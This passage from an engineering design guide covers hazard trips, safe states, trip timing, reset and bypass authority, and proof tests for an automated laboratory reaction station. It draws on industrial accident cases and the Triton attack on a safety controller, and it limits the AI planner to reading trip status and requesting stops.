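Most of these rules leave the choice of protection to the engineer. On the example station, the engineer has to protect against four hazards: the reactor can overheat, the pump can dose reagent into an unstirred vessel, the robot arm can move while somebody has the door open, and two incompatible chemicals can come into contact.

### Which hazards have a limit

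A trip needs a quantity to measure and a value at which to act. Three of the four hazards have both.

| Hazard | What the trip measures | Limit | What the trip does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Temperature of the liquid | 135 °C | Cuts power to the heater and pump; leaves stirring and cooling on |
| Dosing without stirring | Movement in the liquid | None for 10 seconds | Cuts power to the pump and heater; keeps the stirrer off until a reset |
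| Arm moving with the door open | Two door switches | Door not shut | Cuts power to the arm's motors |
| Incompatible mixture | Nothing that gives a warning in time | None | No trip |

No sensor would detect an incompatible mixture in time, so the laboratory has to keep the chemicals apart, using separate waste bottles and differently shaped connectors for the acid and bleach lines. A chemist should also approve any pair of substances that the station has not combined before.

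Limiting the quantity of reagent helps when the laboratory knows how much heat the reaction releases. If the reaction releases 2 kJ per millilitre of reagent, a 25 mL bottle can supply 50 kJ, which would heat the reactor from 120 to 145 °C even if the pump emptied the bottle at once.

The same approach works for the heater. An 800 W heater stuck on can take the reactor to 420 °C, but a 250 W heater would take it only to 20 + 250/2 = 145 °C. J-PARC similarly reduced the maximum current of its magnet supply after its accident. The smaller heater would need 27 minutes instead of 5 to warm the reactor from 20 to 120 °C. This delay hardly matters in a twelve-hour synthesis, but it would on a station that runs short experiments all day.

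The station would still need the trip with the smaller 250 W heater, which could reach 270 °C if somebody insulated the vessel and halved its heat loss. The rest of the design assumes that the laboratory keeps the 800 W heater.

### Choosing the safe state

Cutting all power is appropriate for the robot arm but can be dangerous for a reaction that releases heat. Stirring carries hot liquid to the cooled walls of the vessel, so stopping the stirrer reduces cooling (AIChE, *The agitator stopped! Now what??*, 2023). The over-temperature trip therefore leaves the stirrer and cooling pump running.

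Similarly, the HAICU experiment's interlock cuts power to an overheating magnet but keeps its cooling water running, according to HaicuWiki. If there is a leak, it cuts the power and also closes the main water valve. The station's emergency stop should likewise cut power to the arm, heater and dosing pump but leave the cooling on.

A power cut stops the stirring and cooling. If the stirrer and cooling pump together draw 50 W, a 50 watt-hour battery supply can run them for an hour. The heater and dosing pump should not be on that supply.

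Restarting a stirrer can be more dangerous than leaving it off. AIChE (2018) describes a 1993 accident at a German factory in which a 36-cubic-metre reactor received caustic soda over about five hours. The reaction releases heat, but this batch needed steam to stay at its usual temperature. Staff then found that the stirrer had been off throughout and started it. The unreacted chemicals mixed, the temperature passed 160 °C, and a second reaction began. About 10 cubic metres escaped through a relief valve and contaminated nearby homes.

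AIChE also describes a fatal accident at an American resin plant. An operator added solvent at 21 °C to resin at about 221 °C without realising that the agitator had stopped. When he turned it back on, the solvent vaporised and sprayed out of the vessel, and the vapour exploded. One employee died and eight others needed medical attention.

For this reason, the station's stirring trip keeps the stirrer off until a person has worked out how much unreacted reagent the vessel contains. Restarting with a third of a millilitre is harmless, but if the pump's record shows 40 mL, the person should get a chemist's advice before restarting. AIChE recommends collecting the temperature and pressure history, how long the stirrer was off, and what went into the vessel during that time.

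The need for steam at the German factory was a clue that the chemicals were not reacting. Software on the station could look for the same clue in the heater's average power, which should fall from 200 to about 133 W during normal dosing. If it stays at 200 W, unreacted reagent is probably collecting. This check could also reveal a stirrer whose motor is turning without moving the liquid.

### Timing the over-temperature trip

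In the examples so far, the cut-out acted at exactly 150 °C, with no delay. A real cut-out has to act earlier because the probe warms more slowly than the liquid, and heat keeps flowing from the heating jacket after the power goes off.

Suppose the probe sits in a metal pocket and lags 25 seconds behind the liquid. The logic waits 5 seconds to reject electrical noise, and the contactor opens within another second, for a total delay of 31 seconds. At 135 °C the reactor loses 230 W, so at full power it warms at (800 − 230)/2,000, or about 0.285, degrees per second. It gains about 9 degrees during the delay and another 5 from heat stored in the jacket, so it peaks at about 149 °C.

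This design would not work with a slower probe. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining industry magazine PTQ, gives a typical response time of 5 to 40 seconds for such a pocket. The table compares the 25-second probe with a 40-second one.

| Trip setting | Probe lag | Total delay | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 °C | 25 seconds | 31 seconds | 149 °C |
| 135 °C | 40 seconds | 46 seconds | 153 °C |
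| 130 °C | 25 seconds | 31 seconds | 144 °C |
| 130 °C | 40 seconds | 46 seconds | 148 °C |

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require a safety function to respond within the "process safety time", according to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, 2026). Engineers disagree about when that time starts. PTQ counts from the original fault, which gives the station 105 seconds after the heater sticks. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts from the trip setting, which gives 54 seconds.

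The difference matters because a common rule of thumb is to respond in less than half the process safety time. If that time is 54 seconds, the limit is 27 seconds, slightly less than the station's delay. If it is 105 seconds, the limit is about 52 seconds, which would let the reactor reach 154 °C. Kenexis reports that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time". With the trip at 135 °C, the station's maximum is about 36 seconds, allowing for the heat in the jacket.

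Dearden calls the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary and prefers to estimate how much a trip will slow down as it ages. Where deposits may build up and there is no better information, he suggests allowing for slowing of 10% a year. The station's probe would then slow by 2.5 seconds a year and use up the 5-second margin in about two years. A trip set at 130 °C would have enough margin for almost nine years.

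The calculation also assumes that all the heat comes from the heater. If the pump is dosing normally when the heater sticks, the reaction adds 67 W and the peak is almost exactly 150 °C. A trip setting of 135 °C therefore works only with a clean probe and accurate figures. A laboratory that expects deposits should fit a faster probe or, if the controller can hold 120 °C without overshooting by 10 degrees, set the trip at 130 °C.

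### Connections and reset

The over-temperature trip has its own probe in its own port, its own logic, and contactors in the supply cables of the heater and pump. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* expects independence from control "wherever reasonably practicable", even for functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. HSE wrote this guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites, but its other expectations also suit a laboratory. They include competent staff, accurate drawings, periodic testing, and a clear specification of each function.

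The station's specification could be written so that a technician can check every part of it: "If the liquid exceeds 135 °C, disconnect the heater and dosing pump within 31 seconds. Keep stirring and cooling on. Stay tripped until a person presses reset at the station."

The orchestrator and the AI planner can read a spare contact on each contactor, which shows whether the trip has acted, and an isolated output that gives the probe's temperature. They can also request a stop by opening a relay in series with the trip, but closing that relay again cannot clear a trip.

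| Action | Orchestrator or AI planner | Staff elsewhere | Trained person at the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trip's status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a trip setting | No | No | With a key, followed by a test |
| Bypass a trip | No | No | With a key, for a limited time |
| Reset a trip that protects people | No | No | After finding the cause |
| Reset a trip that protects only equipment | No | Once | Yes |

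Steam boilers are a useful comparison because they often run unattended and can explode. *BG01 Guidance on the safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), from Britain's Combustion Engineering Association, allows staff to monitor a boiler and shut it down remotely. After a lock-out, however, someone must reset the boiler in person, and people whose only job is to monitor alarms are not allowed to do this.

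A technician at home might well diagnose the fault correctly from the station's temperature history and a camera image, but neither would reliably show that the heater's relay had welded shut or that the probe had a coating. If the relay had welded shut, a remote reset would immediately send 800 W back into the reactor.

Even at the station, pressing reset should only clear the trip. The heater should stay off until the orchestrator has discarded any commands that were waiting when the trip occurred and then sent a new one.

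The door needs a similar rule. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, quotes the machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1, which requires a stop to last until somebody operates a manual reset and a restart is safe. According to Phoenix Contact, a manufacturer of safety equipment, the standard requires the reset button to be separate, to be placed where the operator can see the whole danger zone, and not to start any movement itself. The reset takes effect when the person releases the button, so taping it down cannot keep resetting the system.

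The distance between the door and the arm also matters, because someone could reach the arm while it is still moving. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 0.8 metres before it does. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) therefore covers where to place interlocked doors and manual controls. If the enclosure is too small to allow enough distance, a lock can hold the door shut until the arm has stopped.

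### The cost of lost runs

The main objection to a local reset is that a needless trip at ten in the evening can waste the whole night. If a laboratory has 20 stations, each with 250 overnight runs and two needless trips a year, it loses 40 of its 5,000 runs, or 0.8%. That is probably acceptable for routine samples, but less so if one of the lost runs uses a year's supply of a rare compound.

The laboratory can often avoid the trip by setting a lower limit in software. CEA describes older boilers with two low-water levels. At the upper level, the burner stops and then restarts automatically once the water recovers, while at the lower level it stays off until someone finds the cause. Similarly, the station's control software could turn off the heater at 128 °C and let it resume at 120 °C. The temperature would then normally reach the 135 °C trip only if a fault defeated this soft limit.

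Another approach is to delay the trip. PTQ describes a refinery trip with two settings, one of which acts only after a delay, so the control system has time to correct less severe faults. The designers still had to show that the trip would work with "no credit taken for favourable control action". The station's reactor warms too quickly for a long delay. With the trip set at 130 °C, a 20-second delay would use up nearly all the extra margin that the lower setting provides.

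Remote reset is easier to justify when a trip protects only equipment. If a vacuum pump stops because its motor is hot, the worst result of restarting it may be a ruined motor. One remote reset is reasonable, but after a second trip the pump should stay off until someone visits it. The laboratory also has to check what else depends on the pump. If the pump removes solvent vapour from an enclosure, a trip also affects people.

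Unattended running also needs a rule for lost communication. When the monitoring link to a remotely monitored boiler fails, CEA requires an alarm if a competent operator visits every day, and both an alarm and a shutdown if visits may be 72 hours apart. A laboratory could similarly let a station finish an overnight run after a network failure but stop it over a weekend. An automatic text message is not enough by itself, because it won't arrive if the phone link has failed. A regular "still working" signal solves this if its absence raises an alarm at the other end.

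### Acceptance and proof tests

Before the station handles chemicals, an engineer should repeat the water test with the over-temperature trip lowered to 60 °C and extend the test to the rest of the station.

| Test | Method | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the control computer | Stop the program while it is heating, then repeat with the program frozen | The heater loses power after the water passes 60 °C |
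| Freeze a reading | Replace the controller's thermocouple with a signal fixed at 50 °C | The same |
| Cut the network | Unplug the cable while heating | The same, and an alarm reaches the person on call |
| Command a forbidden temperature | Request 210 °C, then disable the soft limit and request it again | The software refuses the first request; the trip stops the second |
| Trip the real final element | Measure the current in the heater's supply cable | No current, even though the controller still requests full power |
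| Stop the mixing only | Remove the stirring bar and leave the motor running | The pump stops within 10 seconds |
| Open the door | Move the arm slowly with nobody in reach | The arm stops and does not restart when the door closes |
| Interrupt the mains | Switch the power off and on after a trip | The heater, pump and arm stay off |
| Disconnect the trip's own probe | Unplug it while heating | The heater loses power |

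The crash test must also cover the restart. In a test of EPFL's interlock, for example, the engineer should prevent the program from restarting and confirm that the power goes off when the heartbeat relay's bypass timer runs out.

The water tests can also check the trip's timing. Half a litre of water has about the same heat capacity as the reactor in the calculation. At full power and with a trip setting of 60 °C, the water should peak at about 75 °C. A peak of 80 °C would mean a delay of about 46 seconds, which is too long for a setting of 135 °C. These figures ignore the vessel's heat capacity, so the engineer should record the first measured peak and compare later tests with it.

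Where deposits may slow the trip, Dearden suggests testing response times more often at first, for example after 3, 6 and 12 months. The technician should run the timing test before cleaning the probe, because a test afterwards would not show how slowly the trip had been responding in use. The technician should also compare the probe with a reference thermometer.

CEA expects boiler operators to do the required limiter tests before leaving a boiler unattended. A shorter test for the station takes a minute and can be done before a weekend run. Somebody turns the trip's dial down until the heater loses power, checks the current, and returns the dial to its mark. This does not test whether the probe is in the liquid, so it cannot replace the full test.

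### Bypass control

Passwords are weak protection against misuse of a bypass. In August 2004, technicians in Ontario, California, were repairing a computer-controlled chamber that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, an explosive gas. After running a test cycle with no products inside, they asked to skip the final steps that wash the gas out. The maintenance supervisor agreed and told a technician the password, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2006).

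When the technician opened the door slightly, a ventilation duct opened automatically and carried gas to a pollution control device with an open flame. The flame travelled back to the chamber, which exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room.

An earlier step had removed only 55 to 60% of the gas, but the supervisor and technician believed it had removed all of it. CSB estimates that the chamber still contained 18% ethylene oxide, which can explode at any concentration above 2.6%. The chamber's sensors measured pressure, not gas concentration, so nobody could check how much gas remained. A password could also override both door interlocks. CSB criticised the company for giving the supervisor this authority without making sure that he understood the danger.

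The station should have a separate key for each bypass, and only people who can explain the hazard should hold a key. Turning the key lights a lamp beside the reactor and starts a timer that ends the bypass after an hour. Whoever turns the key also records why they need the bypass and what will protect the reactor in the meantime.

A lower voltage can sometimes provide that protection. A simple heating element that draws 800 W at 230 V draws about 183 W at 110 V. A technician who needs to work on the over-temperature trip while the reactor is warm can power the element from a 110 V transformer. Even if the heater then stuck on, the reactor would settle at about 111 °C.

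### Software changes and the Triton attack

The laboratory can update the orchestrator or replace the AI planner without retesting the over-temperature trip, because neither can reset the trip or change its setting. It must recheck the timing after changing the heater, vessel, probe or solvent. It must also do so after updating the firmware in the trip or in any instrument whose behaviour the design relies on, such as a hotplate that stays off after a power cut. HSE expects the management of such changes to include software backups and control over access to software functions.

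If several stations share a safety PLC, the laboratory also has to protect the PLC's program. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East through the plant's networks and installed malicious software called Triton. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), Triton gave them complete remote control of the safety system. Bugs in the software revealed the attack. The attack triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns, according to the Justice Department's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

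Without those bugs, the plant might have kept running normally with its protection compromised. According to an American analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), a degraded safety system does not make a correctly functioning process misbehave. An accidental change to a trip setting doesn't either, so its effect could stay hidden until the next demand or proof test.

The controller had a physical key switch that could have helped, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the key was in the "program" position during the attack. The plant had also connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice.

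A laboratory can avoid both mistakes cheaply. Staff should turn the key to the "run" position, remove it, and store it away from the controller. The FBI recommends a locked cabinet, an isolated network for the safety system, and an alarm whenever the switch is in the "program" position. It also recommends a one-way link for any data that other systems need. For a single station, the spare relay contact already provides this link, because the orchestrator can read it but cannot send a command back through it.
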